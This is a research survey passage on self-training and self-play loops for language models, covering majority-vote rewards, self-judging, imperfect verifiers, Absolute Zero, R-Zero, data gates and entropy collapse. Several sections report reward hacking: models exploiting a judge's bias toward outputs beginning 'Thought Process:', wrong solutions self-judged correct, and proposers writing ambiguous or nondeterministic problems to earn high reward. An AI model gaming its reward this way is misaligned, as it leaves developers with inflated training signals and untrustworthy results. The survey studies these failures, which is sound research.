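If rewarding agreement narrows a model's answers, a bonus for unusual answers might keep them varied. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) works out how large the bonus has to be. With a small bonus, the model always settles on one answer, and with a large one, its answers stay spread out. For bonuses in between, the outcome depends on where the model starts.

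Their threshold is easy to derive for a model that is close to collapse. Suppose G − 1 of its G answers agree and one differs. Each answer earns a bonus of c × ln(G/N), where N is the number of answers identical to it. The leading answer earns 1 + c ln(G/(G − 1)) and the odd one out earns c ln G. The rare answer does better when

c > 1 / ln(G − 1)

With groups of eight, c has to be above 0.514. If the algorithm adds the bonus after GRPO rescales the rewards, c has to be two to three times higher. This may explain why researchers using similar bonuses have had to tune the strength by trial and error.

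Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that half of the model's initial majority answers were wrong. Without a bonus, between 66% and 79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed onto one answer after 200 steps. With c = 0.6, at most 2% had. The benefit came at a price:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes alone | 48.1% | 56.1% |
| Majority votes with bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% |

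Pass@1 had been 35.4% before training, so the bonus kept correct answers available but removed nearly all the gain in pass@1. When a separate model picked the best of 32 solutions, it was right 56.9% of the time with solutions from the model trained with the bonus, 52.6% with those from the model trained without it, and 60.3% with those from the model before training. On these deliberately difficult problems, not training would have been better if a good selector was available.

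A bonus of this kind also can't correct the model when its most common answer is wrong. Hwang and Hwang prove that, when problems are considered one at a time, any method that treats all answers alike keeps them in the same order of probability. Correcting the model requires some way to distinguish the right answer from the most common one.

### Models that judge their own work

A judge could in principle make that distinction, but a model that trains on its own verdicts may change its standards. In *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, Li, Sun and Deng (2026) describe a judge that had to infer from a conversation what the user wanted and decide whether a response complied. They repeatedly trained it on its own previous verdicts. Each new version accepted fewer of the same responses, until the judge rejected nearly all of them. Its individual criticisms still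 looked plausible, so nobody reading a few of them would have noticed the drift. The work is ongoing and the paper gives no figures for it, so it shows that such drift can happen but not how common it is.

They recommend a fixed judge, which prevents drift, but the model in training can still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a case in which 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to approve anything that began like reasoning. With another judge, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly to empty answers. In one study of self-certainty, a frozen copy of the model was a worse scorer than the current model. Training began to exploit the frozen copy near step 100, while the current model held up for the full 150 steps.

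Self-judgement worked better when checking was easy. He et al. trained Qwen3 models on puzzles that require combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, and had each model judge its own solutions. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the model learned to produce wrong solutions that it judged correct, but accuracy then recovered and the true success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned model's success rate rose from just over 60% to more than 80%, while the base model improved with only one of the two judging prompts tested. He et al. count this as an external reward because arithmetic has a definite answer, but the verdicts came from the model. The result supports the idea that a generation-verification gap can sustain training for a while, though the gap is unusually wide on this task.

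### Adding a few outside checks

Some remedies need little or no new information. Shafayat and colleagues found that they could stop training near its peak by holding back 1% of DAPO with true answers. They also had the original model produce all the majority labels before training. This kept training stable with similar accuracy, since a model can't change a fixed label by agreeing with itself. Wilson and colleagues are less keen on fixed labels because they delivered much less of the useful update than fresh votes did in their measurements. Training on the easiest third of DAPO also delayed reward hacking, and after three passes the model did about as well as one trained on true answers to the whole set. The researchers could find the easy problems without labels by looking for strong majorities.

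None of these can fix a majority that is consistently wrong. That requires an outside signal, and the studies collected in *Checking the Checkers* suggest that a fairly small one may be enough.

One method picks an answer by vote and rewards it only if a Lean proof confirms it. A model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with true labels, and results for two other models were similarly close. The check can still be wrong, because software first has to translate the problem and the proposed answer into Lean, and the translation may contain errors. The pipeline's approvals were correct 84.5% of the time.

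Another method uses true labels for a fifth of the problems. This prevented collapse when the researchers selected those problems deliberately, but not when they picked them at random. The difference makes sense if most majority labels are already right or too scattered to do harm, because a true label then helps mainly when it corrects a confident mistake.

A third uses tools such as code execution to give some votes extra weight. Only 25% to 39% of the answers that the tool approved were correct, yet the weighted votes beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every answer the tool rejected made results worse. A tool's approval can help identify right answers even when most of the answers it approves are wrong. For example, if a model is right 10% of the time, and a tool approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, 25% of the approved answers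 are right, which is two and a half times the original rate.

### How much error a verifier can make

Whether an imperfect verifier helps or harms depends on the same comparison of rates. Rad and colleagues found that random mistakes mostly just slow training as long as the verifier accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. But mistakes can also lower the final result, and accepting wrong answers does more damage than rejecting right ones. In programming experiments where the two acceptance rates differed by 30 percentage points, training scored 14.6 with a verifier that mostly erred by accepting wrong answers, 16.0 with one that mostly erred by rejecting right ones, and 20.8 with no errors.

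*Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which reversing all the rewards for up to 15% of problems kept the best validation result within two points of training without errors. Reversing the rewards for just 10% of individual solutions lowered the result by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This larger drop would not be expected from Wilson and colleagues' measurements, in which random flips left the direction of the update unchanged, but random errors also weaken the signal and add noise.

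Some models tolerate wrong rewards much better than others. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions.

Rahman and colleagues tested a more realistic kind of error, replacing correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. Most models tolerated up to 30% wrong labels. Qwen models trained on mathematics or science still improved when 70% of labels were wrong, but Llama models, and a Qwen model working on unfamiliar graph puzzles, got worse at 50% or more. On mathematics, the Llama model's training reward rose almost as quickly with wrong labels as with right ones, so the reward curve did not show that the model was learning wrong answers. In all these experiments, the problems came from outside the model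 and stayed the same throughout, so the labels were the main possible source of error.

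## Experiments in which the model writes its own problems

A fixed set of problems limits a self-training loop even when the verifier is perfect. The model eventually solves every problem in the set that it can, and the rest give it nothing to learn from. Self-play could remove this limit by having a proposer write new problems for a solver to answer. In short runs, this has raised scores about as much as training on human-written problems. In longer runs, proposers tend to run out of useful problems or write bad ones that still get a high reward.

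### How Absolute Zero works

The best-known loop of this kind comes from Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*. One language model plays both roles, and the Python programming language provides the outside signal. Every problem concerns a program, an input and the output that the program returns for that input. Each round has five steps:

1. As proposer, the model sees a few of its earlier problems and writes a different one, usually a short program with an input.
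2. Python runs the program twice. The problem is valid only if the program runs without errors, avoids a list of risky software packages and returns the same output both times.
3. As solver, the model sees part of the problem and works out the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples.
4. Python checks the answer. Any input that gives the right output counts, and a program also has to work on examples that the solver hasn't seen.
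5. Reinforcement learning updates the model for both roles.

The model can use Python to set problems it can't yet solve. It can write a program without knowing what it will return, and running the program gives the answer.

The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

proposer reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

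If the solver makes eight attempts at a problem, the reward is 0.875 if it succeeds once, 0.5 if it succeeds four times, and zero if it never succeeds. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest problems that the solver can sometimes get right. It does not depend on why a problem is hard, which caused trouble in later experiments.

Zhao and colleagues trained several models this way and tested them on three programming benchmarks and six in mathematics. These are the average scores for models with 7 billion parameters:

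| Model | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base model | 52.0 | 27.5 |
| The same model after Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5's own instruction-tuned version | 56.3 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 56.6 | 23.9 |
| The same model after Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 |

The trained Coder model averaged 50.4 overall, compared with 48.6 for the best earlier model, which had trained on 57,000 human-curated mathematics problems. But after training, the base model only roughly matched the version of Qwen2.5 that its developers had already tuned to follow instructions. Absolute Zero worked as a substitute for human-written problems here, and the scores provide little evidence that it improved the model more than ordinary training would have.

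The large gains in mathematics are surprising because all the practice problems were about code. Zhao and colleagues point out that six models trained on human-curated programming problems improved at mathematics by only 0.65 points on average. That comparison is a little unfair, because four of the six started from the instruction-tuned version, which already scored 37.0. The other two started from the Coder model and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than Absolute Zero's 15.2.

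Training only the solver, and not the proposer, lowered the base model's overall average slightly, from 46.8 to 45.4. Removing the earlier problems from the proposer's prompt had a larger effect, lowering the average to 43.8, perhaps because the new problems were less varied. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. A Llama model gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from an existing method that uses human-written problems.

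### R-Zero and its falling label accuracy

Many subjects have no equivalent of running a program. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore replaced Python with a majority vote. Their proposer writes mathematics questions, the solver answers each one ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label. If p̂ is the share of answers that match it, the proposer earns

1 − 2 |p̂ − ½|

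minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. An ambiguous question can also split the solver's answers evenly, so it can earn as much as a good hard one. To remove some of the bad questions, the researchers kept only those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agreed.

After three rounds, R-Zero had raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.9. Training on human-labelled problems instead gave an average of 50.6. On three tests of general reasoning, R-Zero raised the average from 26.3 to 31.2. (The gains in the paper's abstract differ slightly from those in its tables.) Training on questions from an untrained proposer raised the mathematics average only to 45.0, so training the proposer contributed more than it did in Absolute Zero.

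Performance fell in the fourth round. The questions had been getting harder, and the majority answer was right less and less often. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check samples of the labels and found that their accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. A separate check with Gemini gave lower figures, falling from 71.0% in the first round to 42.2% in the fourth.

But wrong labels don't fully explain the decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to get worse after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 48.8% of its labels were correct. The researchers suspect that training only on self-generated data also reduced the model's variety or amplified its biases. When one model filled both roles, its labels were less accurate from the start and its performance peaked after a single round.

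### What "zero data" leaves out

In both papers, "zero data" means that people supply no problems or answers for the self-play stage. The models were already pretrained on human text, and Absolute Zero's published algorithm lists a pretrained model as its first requirement. The only example program that Zhao and colleagues supplied returns its input, and they say the model could have started without it. The model can invent varied exercises from so little because its pretraining data contained a lot of human-written code. AlphaZero, by contrast, started with random weights and learned only from the rules and its own games.

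Human knowledge also enters through the prompts. R-Zero's proposer is instructed to act as an expert setter of competition problems and to avoid famous ones, which a model could not do if it had never been trained on such problems. What the model learned in pretraining also affects how much it gains. Qwen2.5-Coder started with a lower mathematics score than the general Qwen model but finished slightly ahead. These experiments show that a pretrained model can write useful exercises for itself, but not that a model can learn to reason without human data.

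### When a gate matters more than the reward

Researchers have mostly tried to stabilize self-play by improving the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that which problems enter the training data matters more. They call the filter for these problems the data gate. In their main experiments, a strict gate admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, any response in a readable format got in.

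One experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model both to write Python programs, as the proposer, and to predict their outputs, as the solver. The solver's reward was based either on the true output or on agreement, meaning the share of its 16 answers that matched the answer being scored. The proposer received a higher reward when the solver failed more often, with failure judged against either the true output or the output that the proposer claimed its program would give.

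The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny language they designed, which has 15 operators and in which every valid expression evaluates to a single whole number. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the tiny language.

| Gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python accuracy | Tiny-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
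| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Every combination tested worked with the gate on, even when the solver's reward did not use the true answers. Without the gate, every Python run fell to almost zero, and scores for predicting inputs and writing code collapsed too.

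The solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same wrong answer every time, a common failure of majority voting. Within about 200 steps, the agreement reward was close to its maximum and true accuracy was close to zero. The poor reward did harm because it was highest for bad problems, since the solver could agree with itself most easily on ambiguous programs.

The solvers rewarded for true outputs failed for another reason. The proposer began to write programs whose output depended on details like random ordering or how Python displays decimals. The same program could give different outputs on different runs, so the "true" output was no longer a reliable standard. The tiny language has no such programs, and there these solvers stayed near their starting level without a gate. Rewarding true outputs was therefore enough to prevent collapse when every problem had a definite answer,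 and the gate was used in Python to ensure that every problem did.

The gate also brings in outside information, because Python determines which problems are sound, though it doesn't give the solver the answers. The runs lasted at most 700 steps. The most stable self-assigned reward that He and colleagues tested on a large fixed set of problems lasted about 1,000 steps before collapsing, so a solver that learns from agreement might still collapse in longer runs, even with a strict gate.

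### Why access to the truth can speed up collapse

Without a gate, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster on Python when its proposer had access to the true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They argue that a proposer with the true outputs writes cleaner, better-structured programs, which make it easier for the solver to settle on one answer. Because the solver's reward doesn't depend on whether that answer is right, it reaches complete agreement sooner.

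In Python, the effect was only on how fast the runs collapsed, since both ended near zero. In the tiny language, the solver paired with the better-informed proposer finished with the higher accuracy, 0.38 compared with 0.18. The paradox is a good reason not to assume that improving one half of a loop will improve the whole, but there is little evidence that the paradox occurs generally.

### Small leaks and late warnings

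Pu and colleagues also tested gates that let through a fixed share of the programs that should have failed. In these runs, the solver learned from agreement and the proposer learned from its own claimed outputs.

| Share of bad programs admitted | What happened late in training |
|---|---|
| 0% | Python accuracy was 0.674, and the solver's reward exceeded its true training accuracy by 0.16 |
| 5% | Python accuracy was 0.668, but the excess had grown to 0.44 |
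| 20% | Python accuracy was 0.651 |
| 40% | Python accuracy was 0.004, but the average over a wider mix of tests was still slightly above its starting level |
| 70% | The wider average had also fallen below its starting level |

The problem therefore appeared in the training measures at a much lower leak rate than in the validation tests. This is most likely because the training figures include the leaked programs, on which the solver can earn a high reward for a wrong answer, while the validation problems are all sound. Pu and colleagues think that repeated practice on older problems protects the model for a while, though they have no full explanation. The damage took even longer to appear in the wider average because it included easier and less closely related tasks. A developer who watched only that average could miss the complete loss of the skill that the loop was training.

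Rad and colleagues found that training on fixed problems improves a model if the verifier accepts a larger share of good answers than of bad ones. Their rule applies only loosely here, because the gate checks problems rather than answers, but it suggests that a 40% leak should not stop a model from improving, since the gate still admits a larger share of good programs than of bad ones. In self-play, however, the admitted programs also influence what the proposer writes next, so errors in one round can produce more errors in the next.

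### When the proposer runs out

A strict gate kept training stable, but the model still stopped improving. When both roles learned from true outputs, the model improved quickly for about 160 steps, while the proposer was still supplying new problems. It then improved more slowly by practising on old problems, until it stopped improving at about step 440. In the strictest run of the leak experiment, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs late in training were usable.

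Loosening the gate did not fix the shortage of usable problems. Their share stayed about the same with leaks of up to 20% and rose only in runs where the solver had collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that the shortage arose because, as the solver improved, the proposer could not come up with enough new problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for it.

They also tried a strict gate for the first 150 steps and a 5% leak afterwards. By step 450, Python accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 when the gate stayed strict throughout. They suggest occasionally adding outside problems, which would restore some of the dependence on human data that self-play is meant to remove.

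### Keeping problems relevant

A problem can pass a strict check and have the right difficulty but still be useless. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Lean, where a computer checks every proof. The researchers started with 3,323 theorems, most translated by software from human-written problems, and tried to prove as many as possible with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

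For each theorem the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes an easier, related one. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores it for relevance and clarity. If the solver proves a share s of its attempts and the Guide's score is g, the proposer earns

(1 − s) × g

The proposer gets no reward for problems that the solver never proves or for the easiest 30% of the batch. Because the reward is the product of the two scores, the proposer can't make up for an irrelevant problem by making it difficult.

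Without the Guide, the proposer eventually learned to write long, convoluted theorems. More than 80% of them ended in a chain of alternatives ("this or that or the other"), compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems, and the new theorems' conclusions were nearly ten times as long as the originals'. The solver could prove more of these new theorems than before, but they did not help it prove the original ones. With the Guide, the new theorems stayed about as long and as simple as the originals.

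The Guide had a smaller effect on the number of theorems proved. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate what share of the theorems each method would eventually prove, and got 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. Their estimates varied by about 1.1% when they refitted the curves to part of the data, so the 1.6-point difference is not much larger than the uncertainty. Showing the proposer the unproved theorems mattered more. When the proposer had neither the unproved theorems nor the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

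The full method had an estimated ceiling 7% higher than that of reinforcement learning alone. Within 8 million attempts, self-play proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that the reinforcement learning run never proved in 4 million. After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had proved more of the full list of theorems than a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model could in four tries at each. That is impressive for a model of its size, but it had made about 1,900 attempts for every theorem on the list, counting those on its practice problems, and the larger model had done no such practice. The experiment measures how many theorems on a fixed list the model can prove with repeated attempts, and doesn't test whether it got better at other mathematics.

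Two other versions show how the roles depend on each other. When the proposer stayed fixed, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer wrote and ran out of useful ones. When the solver trained with an algorithm that made its answers too uniform, it solved each problem either every time or never. The proposer then received zero reward for every problem, so it stopped learning too.

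The Guide doesn't train during the main run, so its standards can't drift, but people had to set them. The researchers read generated problems during a long trial run, noted the flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise them. They also fine-tuned the Guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini so that it would use the right format. They expect harder problems to need a Guide that learns which problems help.

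### Documents, search and learnable information

Another way to keep problems useful is to give the proposer new material to write about. SPICE, one of the methods that Bailey and colleagues list, bases its problems on a collection of documents. If the proposer can see a document and the solver can't, the answer can come from the text, so no vote is needed. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a search environment in a similar way. Its proposer writes questions that require several steps of searching and reasoning, and these get harder as the solver improves. Both approaches still depend on human data, since people wrote most of the documents, but they give the model facts it may not have learned.

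Having the model write variations on existing problems is less ambitious than having it write new ones. A variation that keeps the original's answer needs no new label, and an easier version of an unsolved problem can help the model work up to solving it, as in Bailey and colleagues' method. The range of the variations still depends on the original problems.

Pu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Liu, Qi, Du and He, whose title states that self-play evolves only when the process "ensures learnable information gain". On this view, difficulty alone is a poor guide to a problem's value. A convoluted theorem, for example, may teach the solver only how to handle convoluted theorems. A useful problem contains structure that the solver can learn but hasn't yet, which is close to what epiplexity measures. A proposer that isn't improving and has no new source of problems will eventually run short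 of such structure.

The condition is hard to measure, particularly for tasks without definite answers. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a learned judge to the proposer and solver so that they can work on open-ended tasks. This extends self-play to more subjects but brings back the risk that the solver will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Explorer-Zero

Agents that operate software need practice with long tasks, such as finding information in one application and using it in another. The opening screen often doesn't show which tasks are possible, so in *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) the proposer explores a simulated environment, chooses a task and carries it out. The system saves the final state of the environment, along with any intermediate states that the proposer marks as subtasks. The solver starts from the same initial state, with only a written description of the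 task, and has to reach the same result.

The proposer has already reached the final state, so the task is possible. If the solver fails, it still earns a reward equal to the share of subtasks it completed. This partial credit lets the solver learn from tasks it almost never finishes. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward, and with a pass-or-fail reward and a 1% success rate, this happens in about 92% of groups of eight. With partial credit, if all eight attempts fail but each is equally likely to complete none, one or two of the subtasks, the chance that they all earn the same reward is 3 × (1/3)⁸, or less than 0.05%.

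Liu and colleagues tested Explorer-Zero on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated applications. An agent with 30 billion parameters completed 59.67% of the tasks without training on any human-written ones. Training on human-written tasks gave 62.65%, and the best competing self-play method scored 7.74 points lower than Explorer-Zero. Explorer-Zero also beat that method with smaller agents on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. On all three benchmarks, self-play followed by training on human-written tasks worked better than training on human-written tasks alone.

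This is stronger evidence that self-play is useful in practice than another gain in school mathematics would be, because tasks like these take people a lot of work to write. AppWorld's creators reported spending five months on theirs. But people also built the simulated applications and wrote the rules for comparing their states, so self-play replaced only part of the human work. The self-play agent also didn't surpass the one trained on human-written tasks. Each task must end in a state that the proposer itself reached, which ensures that the task is possible but may limit how difficult it can be.

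### Self-play from random weights

All these loops began with a pretrained model. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with two small models that have random weights. One, the generator, writes programs in a tiny language that can in principle express any computation. Each program outputs a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255), and the other model, the learner, trains to predict each next byte. The language has no syntax errors, so even the random strings that an untrained generator writes will run.

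A reward for difficulty would fail here because the generator could earn it by producing random bytes. The researchers reward learning progress instead. For each sequence, they calculate how the learner's weights would have to change to predict it better. They compare this with how the weights have actually changed since the halfway point of training so far:

reward = | ⟨ g, P(θ₁⸝₂ − θ) ⟩ |

Here g is the gradient of the prediction loss, θ is the learner's current weights, θ₁⸝₂ is its weights at the halfway point, and P adjusts for the different step sizes that training uses for different weights. A sequence that the learner already predicts well gives a gradient near zero. Random bytes give a large gradient, but its direction should have little to do with how the weights have been moving. The reward is therefore high for sequences that continue what the learner has recently been learning.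 The formula ignores the sign, so a sequence that would push the weights in the opposite direction could also score well. Cowsik and colleagues chose this formula after trying several alternatives on a small scale.

To find out whether the generator's training mattered, they compared self-play with training on programs drawn at random from the same language, with shorter programs more likely. The learner improved much more slowly with random programs as training data. By round 512, the trained generator had written programs that produced the Fibonacci numbers and sequences that follow quadratic and cubic formulas. The researchers found none of these among 164 million random programs, although they did find simple sequences such as 1, 3, 5, 7. A new learner also learned more from data the generator produced later in its training than from earlier data, so the generator was not simply repeating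 itself.

The learner then had to predict human text, images and audio without having trained on any. Its loss fell with the amount of computing C roughly according to a power law:

L(C) = E + A C^(−α)

where E is a floor that more computing can't lower. The fitted α was 0.123 for web text and 0.141 for 16-bit audio, so ten times as much computing would remove about 25% of the loss above the floor for text and 28% for audio. For images it was 0.145 or 0.066, depending on the order in which the researchers listed the colour values. They say this order made no appreciable difference to how well the model predicted, so the exponents are probably quite uncertain.

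These exponents are similar to, or higher than, published ones for models trained directly on text or images, but self-play is still a worse way to learn about text because its floor is higher. Cowsik and colleagues explain the higher floor by arguing that self-play can discover universal patterns, such as repetition and nesting, by computing, but can't discover contingent facts that way, such as the spelling of a word or the capital of a country.

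Sequences from hand-designed grammars, a simpler source of artificial data with nested structure like that of language, prepared a model better for text and code than self-play did. Self-play gave better results on images, music and speech. Self-play's breadth is the more interesting result, but a developer who wants a language model would have reason to start with the grammars or with human text.

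Self-play may also help as a first stage before ordinary pretraining. A model with 24.4 million parameters that started from self-play needed 320 million tokens of natural audio to reach its final level, compared with 496 million for a model that started from random weights. By the end of training, their losses were much closer. These token counts exclude the self-play stage, which used up to 34 billion generated tokens, though developers could reuse the resulting model for several kinds of data.

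"Zero data" is more accurate here than in the earlier papers, because no natural data changed the weights directly. But the researchers chose the learning rates, batch size and other settings using the loss on web text and DNA, so natural data helped decide which training runs counted as the best. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the trend would continue at the scale of a useful language model.

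Predicting bytes well also doesn't mean a model can do a task. A model can lower its loss on images by learning that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, without being able to recognise what the images show. The learner did pick up a few tasks from examples in its prompt, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers. Models trained on random programs or grammars mostly failed at these. But the tasks depend on simple patterns in the bytes, and answering a question in English requires much more.

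## Measurements of diversity and generality after self-training

Most of the experiments so far scored models mainly on the kind of task the loop trained them on. A model can improve on those tasks while its answers become more alike or its other skills decline, so researchers have to measure these effects separately. They usually find that variety falls. Whether gains carry over to other tasks, and whether the model keeps its old skills, depends more on the training method than variety does. Reinforcement learning on a model's own fresh answers transfers gains and preserves old skills better than fine-tuning on a fixed set of solutions.

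### How rewarding correct answers reduces variety

During reinforcement learning, researchers usually track variety through policy entropy. A policy is the model's set of probabilities for what to write next, and its entropy at one point in an answer is

H = −Σ π(v) log π(v)

where π(v) is the probability of token v and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

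*Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) gives a formula, from a 2025 analysis by Cui and colleagues, for how one training step changes the entropy:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, A)

Here η is the step size and A is the advantage, which is positive for tokens in better-than-average answers. Entropy falls when the covariance is positive, which happens when the tokens with high advantages are mostly ones to which the model already gave high probability.

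Suppose a model chooses between two answers and picks the right one 90% of the time. As training raises this to 100%, the entropy of its answers falls from 0.47 bits to zero. If the model starts at 10% instead, the entropy first rises to 1 bit, when the two answers are equally likely, then falls. Rewarding correct answers can therefore increase variety for a while if correct answers are rare at first.

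In practice they are usually not rare enough. *ENVS* (2026) reports that Cui and colleagues found a positive covariance throughout training with four reinforcement learning algorithms. The losses also compound, because each update uses samples from a policy that earlier updates have already narrowed. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the decline mainly to the tokens that training rewards, and finds that models that lose more entropy have less reliable confidence in their answers.

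Some of this loss is harmless, because entropy falls when a model stops giving wrong answers. The loss is harmful when the model stops giving alternative correct answers as well.

### What entropy says about performance

Cui and colleagues also found that performance R followed entropy closely during training. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports their formula as

R = −a e^H + b

with a and b fitted to each experiment. If a were 20 points and b were 70, reducing H from 0.7 to 0.1 would raise performance from about 30 to 48, and removing the remaining entropy would bring it only to 50. *LightReasoner* (2025) accordingly describes reinforcement learning as largely converting entropy into reward. On this view, a loop with no new source of variety has a ceiling of b − a, and most of the gain comes early.

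The formula describes a correlation, and later work has weakened the case for treating entropy as the cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites conflicting results, including a study in which performance improved when entropy was deliberately minimised. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that entropy can change even when the rewards are random. Its experiments varied only the clipping settings, which limit how far one update can move a token's probability.

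In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with one method scored 71.0% on MATH-500 even though its entropy fell close to zero early in training. The method with the best average score across five benchmarks differed between the 3-billion and 7-billion models, and the methods' ranking by score didn't match their ranking by entropy at either size. A sharp fall in entropy is a reason to look more closely at a model's answers, but it doesn't show that the model has lost anything useful.

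### Variety in wording, method and problems

Entropy measures uncertainty over tokens, so it doesn't distinguish uncertainty between two synonyms from uncertainty between two ways of solving a problem. Wu and colleagues measured variety of wording, meaning and method separately in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They measured variety of method by the share of unique equations in the model's solutions.

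All three measures fell over the rounds, among correct answers as well as wrong ones. The fall among correct answers is more worrying, because discarding mistakes can't explain it. Still, counting equations is a rough way to count methods, since two solutions can use the same idea with different intermediate sums, or reach the same equations for different reasons.

The range of problems a model can solve is separate from the variety of its solutions, since a model could keep five ways of solving one problem and lose its only way of solving another. Pass@k measures this range more directly. Yue and colleagues found that training can narrow it, though training has widened it in other experiments.

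When a model writes its own problems, their variety matters too. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou et al., 2026) had several models write 1,000 tasks each and measured the variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a collection effectively contains. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 wrote the most varied set, which scored only 12.0, and GPT-5.5's set scored 11.1. Prompting with a whole dataset of example tasks raised the score to 29.1, above the dataset's own 20.0. The dataset had only 175 tasks, which may partly explain its lower score, but the low scores without examples suggest that even strong models need outside material to write varied problems.

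Yu and colleagues also report that the average mathematics score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 45.3 to 50.6 over three rounds of training on labels the model had generated itself. Further rounds brought little improvement or lowered the score. Wu and colleagues' loops showed much the same pattern two years earlier, also with small models.

### What it costs to keep answers varied

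The most direct remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the reward. More selective methods act only on the tokens that reduce entropy most. For example, Clip-Cov blocks some updates to tokens with a high covariance between probability and advantage, and KL-Cov penalises large changes to such tokens.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* compares several of these methods after long training runs. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the one trained with DAPO had the highest single-answer accuracy on MATH-500, at 77.2%. Its pass@64 was 92.6%, below the 94.0% for KL-Cov and 94.8% for EP-GRPO. The best method therefore depends on whether users will see one answer or a program can pick from 64.

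Entropy control doesn't guarantee stability either. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov still scored 60.8% after 3,600 steps, but 400 steps later it scored 0.2%, and it never recovered. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required form fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every answer failed, the rewards provided almost no training signal.

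A different approach is to reward pass@k itself, so that a group of k attempts succeeds if any one of them is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the quantity to raise is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which changes with p at the rate

k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

Compared with an ordinary reward, setting k = 8 gives about 7.5 times as much weight to a problem the model solves once in 100 attempts, and only a sixteenth as much to one it solves half the time. Training therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves, which should widen its range, but does little to make it reliable on problems it already solves half the time. This is a disadvantage for users who want a single dependable answer. Hwang and Hwang's bonus for rare answers had a similar drawback, since it raised pass@32 but removed nearly all the gain in pass@1.

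### Sameness across different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that when each model's answers are too uniform, combining the output of several models may restore less variety than expected. They chose 100 of the open-ended requests they had collected from real chatbot conversations and had each model respond to each one 50 times. They then converted the responses into vectors and compared them by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

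Responses from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

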